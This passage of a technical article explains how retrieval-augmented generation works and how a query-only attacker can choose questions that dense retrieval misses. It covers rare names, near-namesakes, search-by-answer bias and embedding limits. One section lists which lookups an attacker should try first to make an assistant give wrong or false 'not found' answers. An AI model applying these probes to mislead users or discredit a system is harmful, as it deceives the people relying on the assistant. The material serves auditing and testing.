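# Adversarial queries against retrieval-augmented generation: how attackers find questions that semantic search fails to answer

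## How retrieval-augmented generation answers a question, and who attacks it with questions

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question in two steps. A search program fetches a few passages from a collection of documents, then a language model writes an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, pairing a language model with a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Companies use RAG on their own files because a model's built-in knowledge stops at the end of its training and, as *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) notes, leaves out private information. For example, a language model can only guess at a firm's travel policy unless it is given the page that contains it.

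The answer depends heavily on whether the search retrieves the right passage. The model normally receives a handful of passages out of thousands or millions, and it still writes a reply if the one with the answer is missing. An attacker who can only type questions can exploit this by asking about facts that are in the documents but that the search fails to retrieve. A question chosen for this purpose is an adversarial query.

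### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a large employer sets up a RAG assistant to answer questions about its staff handbook. An employee asks, "How long do I have to hand in a taxi receipt?" The handbook answers this in only one sentence, which states that taxi fare claims lapse 45 days after the journey. The rest of that page is about parking permits and bicycle storage.

Before the employee types anything, the system cuts the handbook into chunks, which it stores, searches and fetches as units. Suppose this gives 2,000 chunks of about a hundred words each. Lewis and colleagues used the same size and got 21 million chunks from Wikipedia. Commercial products often use larger chunks. The default in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide is 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with neighbouring chunks sharing 400 tokens.

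An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a point in space. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get points close together. One small model that is common in experiments produces 384 numbers per text. A database stores each embedding with the chunk it came from.

When the question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares it with every chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

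$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(c)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(c)\rVert}$$

Here $E(q)$ and $E(c)$ are the embeddings of the question and the chunk. The top of the fraction is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The bottom divides out the vectors' lengths, so only the angle between them affects the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For example, with two numbers per embedding instead of 384, a question at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against a chunk at (1, 0), so the first chunk ranks higher.

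The system sorts the chunks by score and keeps the top k. In the handbook assistant, k is 5, a realistic figure since Amazon's Bedrock service also returns at most five chunks by default, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each fetched chunk and reorders the chunks. A reranker helps only if the first search returns more than k chunks. If the search returns only five, the reranker can reorder those five but cannot add the sixth.

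Finally, the system puts the remaining chunks and the question into a prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from the chunks alone, and the language model writes the reply. Deployed pipelines can be more elaborate. According to OpenAI's documentation, its file-search tool rewrites the question, splits it into several searches, runs keyword and semantic search together, reranks the results and passes up to 20 chunks to the model.

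For an attacker, the most important detail of this design is that the embedding model fixes each chunk's position before anyone asks a question. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* that the similarity function has to let the system compute the passage vectors in advance, because embedding millions of passages for every question would be far too slow. A hundred-word chunk on parking, bicycles and taxi fares becomes a single point, which the system has to use for every later question about any of the three.

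### Searching by meaning and searching by words

Ranking by embeddings goes by the name of dense retrieval, or semantic search. The older alternative is lexical retrieval, which ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. Its standard formula, BM25, appears in *MultiReQA* (2020), a comparison of question-answering search methods, as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

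For each word $q_i$ of the question, $f(q_i,D)$ counts how often the word occurs in the chunk $D$, and IDF is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection. The remaining terms give each repetition of a word less weight than the one before and lower the scores of chunks that are longer than average. $k_1$ and $b$ are adjustable constants; $k_1$ is unrelated to the k in top-k. BM25 and semantic search fail on different questions. OpenAI's guide gives the example "When did we go to the moon?". The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" shares only the word "the" with that question but has a cosine similarity of 65%, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares more words with it but has a similarity of only 28%. BM25 could well do better than semantic search on the taxi question. Few chunks in a staff handbook contain the word "taxi", so BM25 would probably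 rank the right one at or near the top, even though that chunk also covers parking permits.

Neither method does better on every set of ordinary test questions. Karpukhin and colleagues measured how often a passage containing the answer was among the first 20 results. On real Google queries, their dense retriever found one for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, BM25 led by 68.8% to 63.2%. They attribute BM25's lead to the SQuAD question writers having the paragraph in front of them and reusing its words. If that is right, the wording of a question can decide which kind of search succeeds, and the wording is the only thing an outsider fully controls.

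### The chunk in sixth place

In the handbook example, five other chunks discuss receipts and deadlines at length, on topics such as hotel bills, meal allowances and the company credit card. All five score slightly higher than the parking page, which comes sixth. The search ranks this correct chunk above 1,994 others, but the language model still doesn't receive it. This is a retrieval miss, meaning that the collection holds the answer but no chunk containing it is in the top k.

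The usual measure is the hit rate at k, the share of questions for which at least one of the top k chunks contains the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues call it top-k retrieval accuracy, and many papers write Hit@k. For the taxi question alone, the hit rate is 0 at k = 5 and 1 at k = 6. For questions that the collection can answer, the miss rate is one minus the hit rate.

Retrieval also fails on questions that nobody chose with bad intent. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 500 SQuAD questions against 20,958 paragraphs and found an average hit rate of 0.726 with two chunks retrieved (k = 2) and 0.834 with five (k = 5). Even with five chunks, about one question in six missed. The experiment used a small embedding model, so these rates are weak evidence about a strong commercial product. They also depend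 on the scoring rule. Karpukhin and colleagues count a hit when a passage contains the answer string, while Muthyam requires the chunk to come from the paragraph that the question was written about, because short answers such as "South" appear in many unrelated chunks.

A hit rate is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the misses follow a pattern that an attacker could exploit. One system might miss one question in six more or less at random. Another with the same hit rate might do almost perfectly on prose but fail on nearly every question about a table. The second system has a blind spot, a group of facts or questions that it systematically misses, and an attacker who finds it can make the system fail at will.

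### What comes back after a miss

Top-k search always returns k chunks, whether or not they help answer the question. The ranking doesn't show the language model that the important chunk is missing, and *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* concludes that a RAG system cannot rely on the model to notice. The employee who asked about the taxi receipt might get any of four replies.

In the mildest case, the assistant abstains, saying that it cannot answer from the passages it has. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) describes a question that needed two figures 47 lines apart in a 780-page government financial report. A tuned dense retriever never returned both in the same top k results, and the model correctly reported that it could not answer, which the paper calls the best case.

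The assistant may instead say that the handbook sets no deadline for taxi receipts. That sounds like an abstention, but it is a false claim about the whole handbook. An abstention can easily become such a claim. Muthyam's prompt told the model to reply NOT_FOUND if the answer was not in the context. After a miss, that reply is true of the few chunks in the prompt but false of the whole collection, and users can't tell which is meant.

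The third possibility is a wrong answer. The chunk on hotel bills gives a limit of 30 days, so the assistant says 30 days. Tamang and colleagues regard this as the worse case because the search returns one plausible figure and a fluent model uses it.

Finally, the model may be able to answer from what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no fetched document contained the answer. Newer models retain far more from training. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 1,000 factual questions to three commercial RAG products, including one made by their employer, CustomGPT.ai. For 18 of the questions, the answer was nowhere in the collection, so the model had to do without it, as it does when the search misses. Google's product answered in 53 of 54 trials with these questions, and 33 of the 53 answers were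 correct. Tests on public facts therefore hide misses, because the model can often answer without the search. It is unlikely to do so correctly when asked about a rule that exists only in one company's handbook, so an attacker who wants visible failures has good reason to ask about private facts.

### Fetched but not used

A system can give a wrong answer even when its search works. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) list failures from three systems they built. The answer may be missing from the documents, or it may rank below the top k, which is the retrieval miss. The system may fetch the right chunk but drop it while assembling the prompt. Or the model may receive the chunk but fail to extract the answer, typically because the surrounding text is noisy or contradictory. If the parking page had ranked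 third and the assistant had still said 30 days, the language model would be at fault, and a better search would not fix the error.

Fetching more chunks can reduce retrieval failures but make the answers less accurate. When Muthyam raised the number of chunks fetched (k) from 3 to 5, the hit rate went up, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 0.481 to 0.367. That experiment used a small language model with a very short prompt limit, and newer models should suffer much less from two extra chunks.

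Studies disagree about which failure is more common. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) examined 551 wrong answers that a search agent gave to questions requiring several passages. In 382 of them, the agent had never retrieved a required passage. Better search guidance cut this to 234, but the total number of wrong answers fell only to 533 because other errors increased. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for medical questions, where models overrode the evidence they were given in 28.4% of cases and the evidence itself was at fault in 7.0%. The two papers define their categories differently and use different questions, so neither paper's figures can be applied to a system that hasn't been measured.

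*RAGExplorer* (2026), a diagnostic tool, tells these failures apart by checking first whether the ranked results contain enough of the needed evidence, then whether that evidence reached the prompt. It attributes the failure to the language model only if both checks pass. These checks require access to the system's intermediate results, so an outsider who sees only the answer cannot run them.

### The attacker who can only ask

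A query-only attacker can ask the system questions and read what it returns, but cannot change the documents or the software. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack, document poisoning, in which the attacker plants malicious text in the collection for the search to find.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, distinguishes attackers who want a particular output for particular questions from attackers who want to make the system unreliable in general. A query-only attacker looking for misses can have either goal. One may need a written statement that no deadline exists, and another may just want a long list of embarrassing errors. Targeted querying, which means choosing questions because something known about the system suggests they will fail, can serve either goal. Much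 of the research on query-only attacks concerns the opposite aim, making the search return more than it should. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), the attacker poses as a normal user and steers the search toward new documents in order to copy the whole collection. *SNAPRAG* (2026) tries to do this with as few questions as possible.

Attackers also differ in what they know. *SNAPRAG* assumes the attacker knows nothing about the embedding model, the language model or even the subject of the documents. Most real attackers know more. Anyone who opens a staff handbook assistant knows what it is about, and an employee may have a copy of the handbook. An attacker might also know the embedding model (which can be identified just by asking questions), the chunk size or the value of k. Having some of the documents is especially useful, because without them an attacker who is told that the handbook sets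 no deadline cannot tell whether the search missed the deadline or there isn't one.

The third thing that varies is what the interface shows. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, distinguish three levels:

- **Full ranking.** The user sees every passage in order, as in some database search services. The attacker in the handbook case would find the parking page in sixth place and know exactly how narrow the miss was.
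- **Unordered top k.** The user sees the fetched passages, perhaps as a list of sources beside the answer, as in Google's AI Overview or the open-source program OpenWebUI. Five chunks with no mention of taxis are strong evidence of a miss, though they give no idea whether the right chunk came sixth or six-hundredth.
- **Answer only.** The user sees the reply and nothing else, which is common in RAG products. A miss, a gap in the documents and a careless language model can all look alike.

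Some attackers can do more than send queries. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) distinguishes an external user who sees ranked passages from an insider who can inspect the system's internal data.

The attacker may be a customer who wants a company's assistant to deny that an awkward clause exists, or a competitor who wants to copy the documents or show that the product fails. Their questions don't change the answers other users get, so the harm comes from what the attacker does with the reply, or from honest users who hit the same blind spot by accident. Auditors use the same technique, and Garra and colleagues point out that a customer can use questions to check whether a provider runs the model it promised. The system's own testers should be the ones who ask such questions most often. Barnett and colleagues concluded that developers can validate a RAG system only once it is in operation, so someone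 will find its blind spots by asking. Unlike an attacker, a tester can inspect the ranking afterwards and see that the parking page came sixth.

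## Simple fact lookups that semantic search misses

Dense retrieval often misses questions that look very easy. "Where was Arve Furset born?" has one subject, one relation (place of birth) and one answer, which appears in the opening sentence of Furset's Wikipedia article. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) reports that a dense retriever's top three passages for this question were instead about Gard Agdi, a figure in Norse legend; Yrsa, a girl whose mother named her after a dog; and a sailor known as Arvid Noe.

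These passages are the right kind, since they are about people with Scandinavian names and two of them deal with parents and children, but none is about Furset. BM25 should handle this question easily because "Furset" is a rare word.

### Why rare names get lost

An embedding model's training determines how much each difference between texts changes the vector. A typical training set contains many questions about where somebody was born, so the model learns to place such questions near biographical passages. Few or no questions in the set mention Arve Furset, so the model gets little training in distinguishing him from Arvid Noe.

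Semantic search can also confuse names that differ by a couple of characters. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "In what city was John XIX born?". John XIX was a pope who died in 1032, but the dense retriever Contriever's top result was a passage about John X of Antioch, a patriarch born in 1955. Zhang and colleagues think the model mostly matched the common word "John" because it was trained on too few examples where the numeral mattered.

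*What Are You Token About?* (2022) tests this explanation more directly. It converts embeddings back into rankings of words, which show how strongly each embedding still reflects the words of the original text. Among passages that BM25 had found, the dense retriever was more likely to miss a passage when the words it shared with the question ranked low. The paper calls this token amnesia. This correlation could have other causes, but adding word information back into the embeddings improved retrieval, which makes the explanation more convincing.

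*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) reports that text encoders can fail to recognise entities and events even in simple cases. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) finds the same problem in records of businesses and people, where a small difference in the text may mean a different company. General embedding models are designed to match text with similar meaning, so they separate such records poorly. Training on pairs of near-identical records helped substantially.

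### EntityQuestions

Sciavolino and colleagues built a test set, EntityQuestions, to measure how common these misses are. They started from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, for example (Arve Furset, place of birth, Askvoll). They chose 24 common relations, wrote a question template for each, such as "Where was [E] born?", and replaced [E] with the subject's name. To make sure Wikipedia contained the answers, they used only triples that an existing dataset had matched to a Wikipedia sentence. They sampled up to 1,000 facts per relation, which gave about 22,000 questions.

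They then compared BM25 with DPR, the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, by counting how often at least one of the first 20 passages contained the answer. On real Google queries, DPR scored 80.1% and BM25 64.4%. On EntityQuestions, DPR scored 49.7% and BM25 72.0%. Training DPR on four question sets instead of one raised its EntityQuestions score to only 56.7%.

The gap depends heavily on the relation:

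| Fact asked for | BM25 | DPR, trained on Google queries | DPR, trained on four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's child | 85.0 | 19.2 | 33.8 |
| Place of birth | 75.3 | 25.4 | 41.8 |
| Place of education | 73.1 | 26.4 | 41.8 |
| Husband or wife | 89.7 | 35.6 | 48.1 |
| Location of headquarters | 85.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Author of a work | 73.0 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
| Capital city | 90.6 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
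| Country of origin | 21.8 | 21.6 | 28.0 |

DPR did worst on questions about people. When asked who someone's child is, it missed about four times in five, while BM25 missed about one time in seven. Their miss rates were nearly the same on questions about who wrote a book.

Some of the high scores are probably inflated, because here too any passage that contains the answer's text counts as a hit, even when it is about somebody else. DPR scored 75.7% on questions about which position an athlete plays (one table in the paper swaps this question's label with another's). There are few positions, so 20 passages about other athletes will often include the right word, but they give a language model no evidence about the athlete in the question.

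### Popularity, and training on the question

Two things could make these questions hard: the unfamiliar names or the unfamiliar way of asking. Sciavolino and colleagues tested them separately.

When entities were sorted into eight groups by how many Wikipedia links point to them, DPR did well on the most common entities and quickly got worse as they became rarer, whereas BM25's accuracy depended much less on frequency. DPR also did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions than on randomly chosen ones. An attacker can therefore take a question that works for a famous person and make retrieval fail by asking it about an obscure one.

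To test the role of the question pattern, they trained DPR further on up to 8,000 facts per relation, with no part of any name shared between the training and test facts. Accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. On creators it rose from 54.1% to 80.0%, well above BM25. Training on "What is the birthplace of [E]?" improved accuracy just as much on "Where was [E] born?", so the model wasn't just memorising a phrase. Dense retrieval can therefore handle rare names if it has been trained to use them for that relation.

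DPR has separate encoders for questions and passages, so Sciavolino and colleagues retrained each one alone to see which was at fault. Birthplace accuracy reached 72.8% when they retrained only the passage encoder, but 45.4% when they retrained only the question encoder. In a plot of the embeddings, passages that answer birthplace questions originally sat in a tight cluster, which suggests that adjusting the question's vector could not easily single out the right one. Retraining the passage encoder spread them out. This fix is more expensive for an operator than changing the question encoder, because the entire collection has to be embedded again.

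Training DPR on birthplace questions also lowered its score on Google queries from 80.1% to 62.8%. The retrained model still averaged only 56.2% over all of EntityQuestions, and most other relations improved little.

### How newer embedding models do

Newer dense retrievers no longer show DPR's large deficit on EntityQuestions, so the 2021 figures are out of date as evidence about current search products. Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, tested three widely used small models on the same questions. The models gte-base, bge-base and e5-base found the answer in the top 20 results for 70.8%, 71.0% and 72.4% of questions, compared with 71.2% for BM25. Their own retriever, which adds a stored vector for each entity it recognises, reached 76.8%.

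A tie on average can hide a large difference between rare and common names. Zhang and colleagues split EntityQuestions and a similar set, PopQA, by entity frequency. The table shows the share of questions with an answer in the first ten passages, for rare entities (frequency 10 to 100) and frequent ones (above 10,000).

| Retriever | PopQA, rare | PopQA, frequent | EntityQuestions, rare | EntityQuestions, frequent |
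|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 53.8 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| Contriever | 52.3 | 80.0 | 42.9 | 57.3 |
| BGE | 53.9 | 82.4 | 44.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemma | 53.8 | 88.7 | 49.3 | 70.5 |
| NV-Embed | 55.0 | 89.9 | 48.4 | 71.5 |
| RPDR | 74.5 | 81.3 | 54.6 | 62.7 |

The popularity effect is still large in NV-Embed, a much larger model than DPR, which missed 10% of the PopQA questions about frequent entities and 45% of those about rare ones. BM25's advantage on rare entities is less consistent. It leads by 7.6 points on PopQA, but on EntityQuestions Gemma and NV-Embed match or slightly beat it with ten retrieved passages, and BM25 regains a lead of about two points with 20. Zhang and colleagues write that BM25 beats all the dense retrievers on rare entities, but their table does not fully support that.

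The last row shows the result of their fix. They generated questions about rare entities and kept those whose wording a second model could reconstruct from the embedding alone, reasoning that the retriever could learn from these. Training Contriever on them raised its accuracy on rare PopQA entities from 52.3% to 74.5%. Part of this gain may be due to the question-pattern effect, because the generated questions follow templates like those in the test.

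Zhang and colleagues also read 50 questions that the retrained model still missed. In 72% of them, the name had a complex form or rare characters, as in "Ern Noskó". Another 24% were ambiguous, such as who created "Finale", which is the name of both an album and a song. These misses are mostly due to the questions rather than the search, so the miss rates in the table are somewhat too high.

The ready-made models in these two comparisons all date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones have been tested in similar ways. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026), the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model scored 0.381 on searches for entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, against 0.318 for BM25. KaLM-Embedding, another recent model, scored only 0.235 on those searches, though it slightly beat BM25 on Google queries. *RARE* (2026), which tests search in collections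 full of similar documents, finds that dense retrievers beat BM25, but by less in finance, law and patents, where documents overlap more. This is relevant because a company's internal documents tend to repeat each other too.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) compares the methods on searches through program code and picks out three real queries, ordered from rare words to common ones. On the first, which names a specific function, `simplify_regexp`, BM25 scored a perfect 1.00 and dense retrieval scored 0.33. On the second, which uses somewhat more common words, dense retrieval scored 0.83 and BM25 scored 0.61. Two queries are weak evidence on their own, but these fit the pattern in the larger tests.

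### A retrievability score for each entity

EntityQuestions shows that searches for rare entities fail more often, but not which ones will fail. An older idea from information retrieval, retrievability, addresses this by measuring how easily a search system can bring up a given document. Azzopardi and Vinay introduced it in 2008. Researchers run many simulated queries and count how often each document appears near the top. They can then calculate how unequally the system retrieves its documents, much as economists measure income inequality.

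Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, adapt the idea to embeddings and to entities. Their Retrieval Probability Score (RPS) is the share of related queries for which an entity makes the top k:

$$\mathrm{RPS}_k(x)\approx\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_x|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_x}\mathrm{Hit}_k(x,t)$$

Here $x$ is the entity and $\mathcal{T}_x$ is the set of entities that Wikidata links to it directly. $\mathrm{Hit}_k(x,t)$ is 1 if $x$ ranks in the top $k$ when $t$ is the query, and 0 otherwise.

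Each query entity has a pool of 800 candidates, made up of one target and 799 random entities with no direct Wikidata link to the query entity. The text for each query or candidate is the first paragraph of its Wikipedia article. The search ranks the candidates by cosine similarity to the query, with k set to 50.

Suppose the target is a village church, and Wikidata links it to its architect, its village, its diocese, a saint and Romanesque architecture. The church ranks 31st of 800 when the query is the architect, and 95th, 140th, 388th and 612th for the other four. Only the architect gives a hit, so the church scores 1/5, or 0.2. Taghavi and colleagues flag any target that scores below 0.3 as a blind spot.

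The table gives results for the eight retrievers tested. The average scores come from an appendix in which one baseline always predicts a score of zero, so its average error must equal the average score.

| Retriever | Average RPS | Entities scoring below 0.33 | Probe finds the right band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.23 | 75.3% | 79.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.25 | 72.6% | 78.1% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.26 | 71.8% | 75.7% |
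| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.28 | 67.7% | 76.4% |
| GritLM-7B | 0.28 | 67.3% | 76.2% |
| Reason-Embed | 0.29 | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| Jina-v3 | 0.34 | 54.8% | 65.5% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 0.50 | 27.4% | 67.4% |

For seven of the eight models, more than half of all entities fall in the lowest band. ReasonIR, a model trained for searches that need reasoning, does far better than the rest.

### Can the score be taken at face value?

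Taghavi and colleagues conclude from their main chart that Contriever misses nearly 90% of valid opportunities to retrieve a random entity. Contriever's average is about 0.11 in the chart, which conflicts with the 0.23 in the appendix. Ranking the pool at random would score 50/800, or 0.0625, so Contriever's average is either 1.8 or 3.7 times chance, depending on which figure is right.

An entity's score is noisy when it has few links. Even if the ranking were random, the church in the example would get at least one hit in five queries about 28% of the time ($1-0.9375^5$). A score of 0.2 from five queries is therefore weak evidence that the embedding carries any information about the church, and equally weak evidence that it is much worse off than its neighbours.

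The bigger problem is that these queries are paragraphs from articles rather than questions. A user looking for a village church would type its name, not paste in the opening paragraph of the article on Romanesque architecture, so it matters little if that paragraph brings up something else. Also, for models that give a vector for each token, RPS averages only the vectors for the entity's name within the paragraph, while an ordinary search compares vectors for whole texts.

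In other ways the test is too easy. Fifty places out of 800 is the top 6.25%, which would correspond to k = 125 among the handbook assistant's 2,000 chunks, when the real k is 5. The competitors are also random, whereas John XIX is outranked by a similar name, John X. RPS is probably a reasonable way to compare how well models connect related entities, but an operator can't use it to estimate what share of users' questions retrieval will miss.

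Taghavi and colleagues checked the scores against real search results, with mixed success. They took the highest predicted RPS among the entities in each document, then compared documents that the search found with documents that it missed. For Contriever, the found documents scored higher in all six question sets they report. For BGE-M3, the missed documents scored 8 to 10 points higher, out of 100, on a set about everyday physical tasks.

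### Predicting misses from the embedding alone

The most useful claim for an attacker or auditor is that they can predict these scores without running any searches. Taghavi and colleagues trained small statistical models, called probes, to estimate an entity's RPS from its embedding. For each retriever, the best probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.78 with the measured scores.

They also report how often the probe puts an entity in the right band (low, middle or high), shown in the last column of the table above. Those percentages overstate how well the probe works, especially for Contriever. Three quarters of entities are in Contriever's low band, so always guessing "low" is right 75.3% of the time, and the probe adds only four points. For ReasonIR, the largest band holds 43% of entities and the probe is right for 67%, a much larger gain. The correlations are better evidence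 that embeddings hold information about which entities will be hard to retrieve.

### ARGUS

The same paper proposes a repair, ARGUS, which adds explanations of hard-to-retrieve names to a document before the system indexes it. A standard program first picks out the names in each document. The probe then estimates their scores, and ARGUS looks up any name below 0.3 in a reference collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. One variant appends the retrieved paragraphs to copies of the document. The other has a language model write a new version with descriptions of at most five words, so that "St. Peter" might become "St. Peter, Swiss Catholic church in Zurich". Both variants keep the original document in the index.

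Taghavi and colleagues measured the effect with nDCG, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as relevant documents rank closer to the top. Across eight retrievers and three benchmarks, ARGUS added an average of 3.4 points for the first five results and 4.5 for the first ten. Appending paragraphs worked best on ImpliRet, whose questions require facts that a document only implies, with a gain of 6.8 points. These improvements are sizeable because the baselines are low. Contriever, for example, went from 9.0 to 11.6 on BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult questions from fields such as biology and economics.

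It is less clear that the targeting caused the improvement. With BGE-M3, the probe flagged 95% of the names in BRIGHT, so ARGUS explained nearly all of them. Yet on part of that benchmark, ARGUS scored 13.9, while explaining an equal number of randomly chosen names scored 11.5. A random choice of that many names should be almost the same set, so it is hard to see where a gap that large comes from.

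All three benchmarks test reasoning rather than simple lookups, so the gains don't show that ARGUS would fix the failure on "Where was Arve Furset born?". ARGUS also needs a reference work that covers the names in question, and Wikipedia has no article on a company's internal project or warehouse manager.

### When the search favours a familiar answer

Semantic search can also fail because of a question's answer, not just its subject. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* that dense retrievers give higher scores to passages that contain the answer the model would predict. An embedding model starts out as a language model and keeps much of what that model learned. If its training makes "India" the likely answer to a question, its vector for the question may be closer to passages that mention India.

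One test used pairs of one-sentence passages. For the question "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?", one passage reads "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and the other "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". The passages differ only in the country. A search that looked only for the subject and the relation would score them about the same, and over many such pairs each type of answer would score higher half the time.

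In a harder version, the sentence containing the familiar answer states the wrong relation. For a query about Mukul Roy's citizenship, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" should always rank above "Mukul Roy died in India", because only the first sentence addresses citizenship.

To measure how familiar an answer is, they had each model predict the missing word in a prompt such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of", and calculated

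$$x=\log p(\text{India})-\log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

If the model gives India a probability of 0.6 and Bulgaria 0.006, the ratio is 100 and $x$, its natural logarithm, is about 4.6. The test used 1,000 examples with $x$ above zero for each of eight retrievers. The table shows how often each retriever ranked the passage with the familiar answer higher.

| Retriever | Same relation (no bias = 50%) | Wrong relation (no bias = 0%) |
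|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Spider | 66.9% | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 75.0% | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 75.5% | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

Newer and larger models tend to show a stronger bias. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the sentence about the wrong relation first in nearly two thirds of cases. For every retriever, $x$ correlated positively with the score advantage, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52 when the relation was the same and between 0.13 and 0.30 when it was wrong. Avigad and colleagues expect the effect to grow as the underlying language models learn more facts.

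The exact percentages call for some caution because each retriever had its own set of examples, all chosen because the model favoured the usual answer. Some of the "wrong" relations are also very close to the right ones. For questions about a person's employer, the competing sentence could say that the person "is a member of" the organisation, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B chose the competitor 97.5% of the time. For place of death, where the alternatives were more distinct, it did so 31.2% of the time.

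A more basic limit is that the experiment ranks two artificial sentences against each other, so it doesn't measure retrieval misses. The Bulgarian sentence is also false, so preferring the true one does users no harm. To get closer to real searches, Avigad and colleagues used QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several correct answers in natural text. All the retrievers again tended to rank evidence for familiar answers above evidence for unfamiliar ones, even though both were correct. A preference for truth therefore doesn't fully explain the bias. How many misses the bias causes in a real collection is unknown.

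### Which lookups to try first

An attacker who knows only that a system uses dense retrieval would do best to start with obscure names, where the evidence is strongest. The ideal subject has a better-known near-namesake in the same collection. Suppose the staff handbook has several pages on the head office in Marlow Street and one on a small depot in Marlow Lane. "Who is the first-aider at Marlow Lane?" is then a good candidate, because every page about first-aiders fits the type of question and the Marlow Street pages nearly fit the name. (Chunks that omit the name altogether are a separate weakness.)

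Questions about names made of ordinary words are also promising for attackers. When asked where the band Mason Proper was founded, DPR returned pages on George Mason, the history of Freemasonry and the surname Mason. Names with unusual spellings are promising too, and they remained the main weakness of Zhang and colleagues' retriever even after special training.

Obscure subjects also help the attacker because, when the search misses, the language model is less likely to answer correctly from its training alone. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 without search answered 50.3% of PopQA questions about frequent entities but only 22.7% of those about rare ones.

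The relation a question asks about also matters. DPR does worse on questions about a person's family, birthplace or education than on questions about authors or capitals, though nobody has shown that the same is true of current models. It makes sense to avoid relations with few possible answers, because a passage about the wrong subject may contain the right answer by chance.

Attackers could also ask about facts that contradict common knowledge, though this is more speculative. If a company famous for its London head office moved to Leeds last year, old pages that mention London may score higher than the one notice of the move. Search-by-answer bias would lead to this ranking, and the system would then confidently give an outdated answer. A newer embedding model might even make this error more likely.

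Rare names are much less useful to an attacker if the product combines dense retrieval with keyword search, since BM25 can match the spelling. If questions about Marlow Lane keep getting correct answers, the product may be using both.

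## Sets of documents that no query can retrieve

Some questions need two or more documents at once, and the geometry of embeddings limits which documents a search can return together. In the smallest example, each embedding is a single number, and three documents have the embeddings −1, 0 and 1. The search scores them by dot product and returns the top two. If the question's embedding is $q$, the documents score $-q$, 0 and $q$. The search returns the documents at 0 and 1 if $q$ is positive, and those at −1 and 0 if $q$ is negative. If $q$ is zero, all three tie. No wording of the question can make both outer documents score higher than the middle one, because when one scores above 0, the other scores below it.

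A second dimension solves this for three documents. If they are evenly spaced around a circle and a question points midway between any two, those two rank first. With four documents on the circle, though, the two nearest to a question are always neighbours, so a pair on opposite sides can never be the top two.

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limit matters in practice, even though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The paper connects the number of dimensions to the sets of documents a search can return, and presents a test of very simple questions on which leading embedding models do extremely badly. Several papers from 2026 confirm the bad scores but dispute the explanation.

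### Relevance matrices and sign rank

A relevance matrix has one row per question and one column per document, with a 1 where the document is relevant to the question and a 0 elsewhere. For three documents and one question about each pair, it is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

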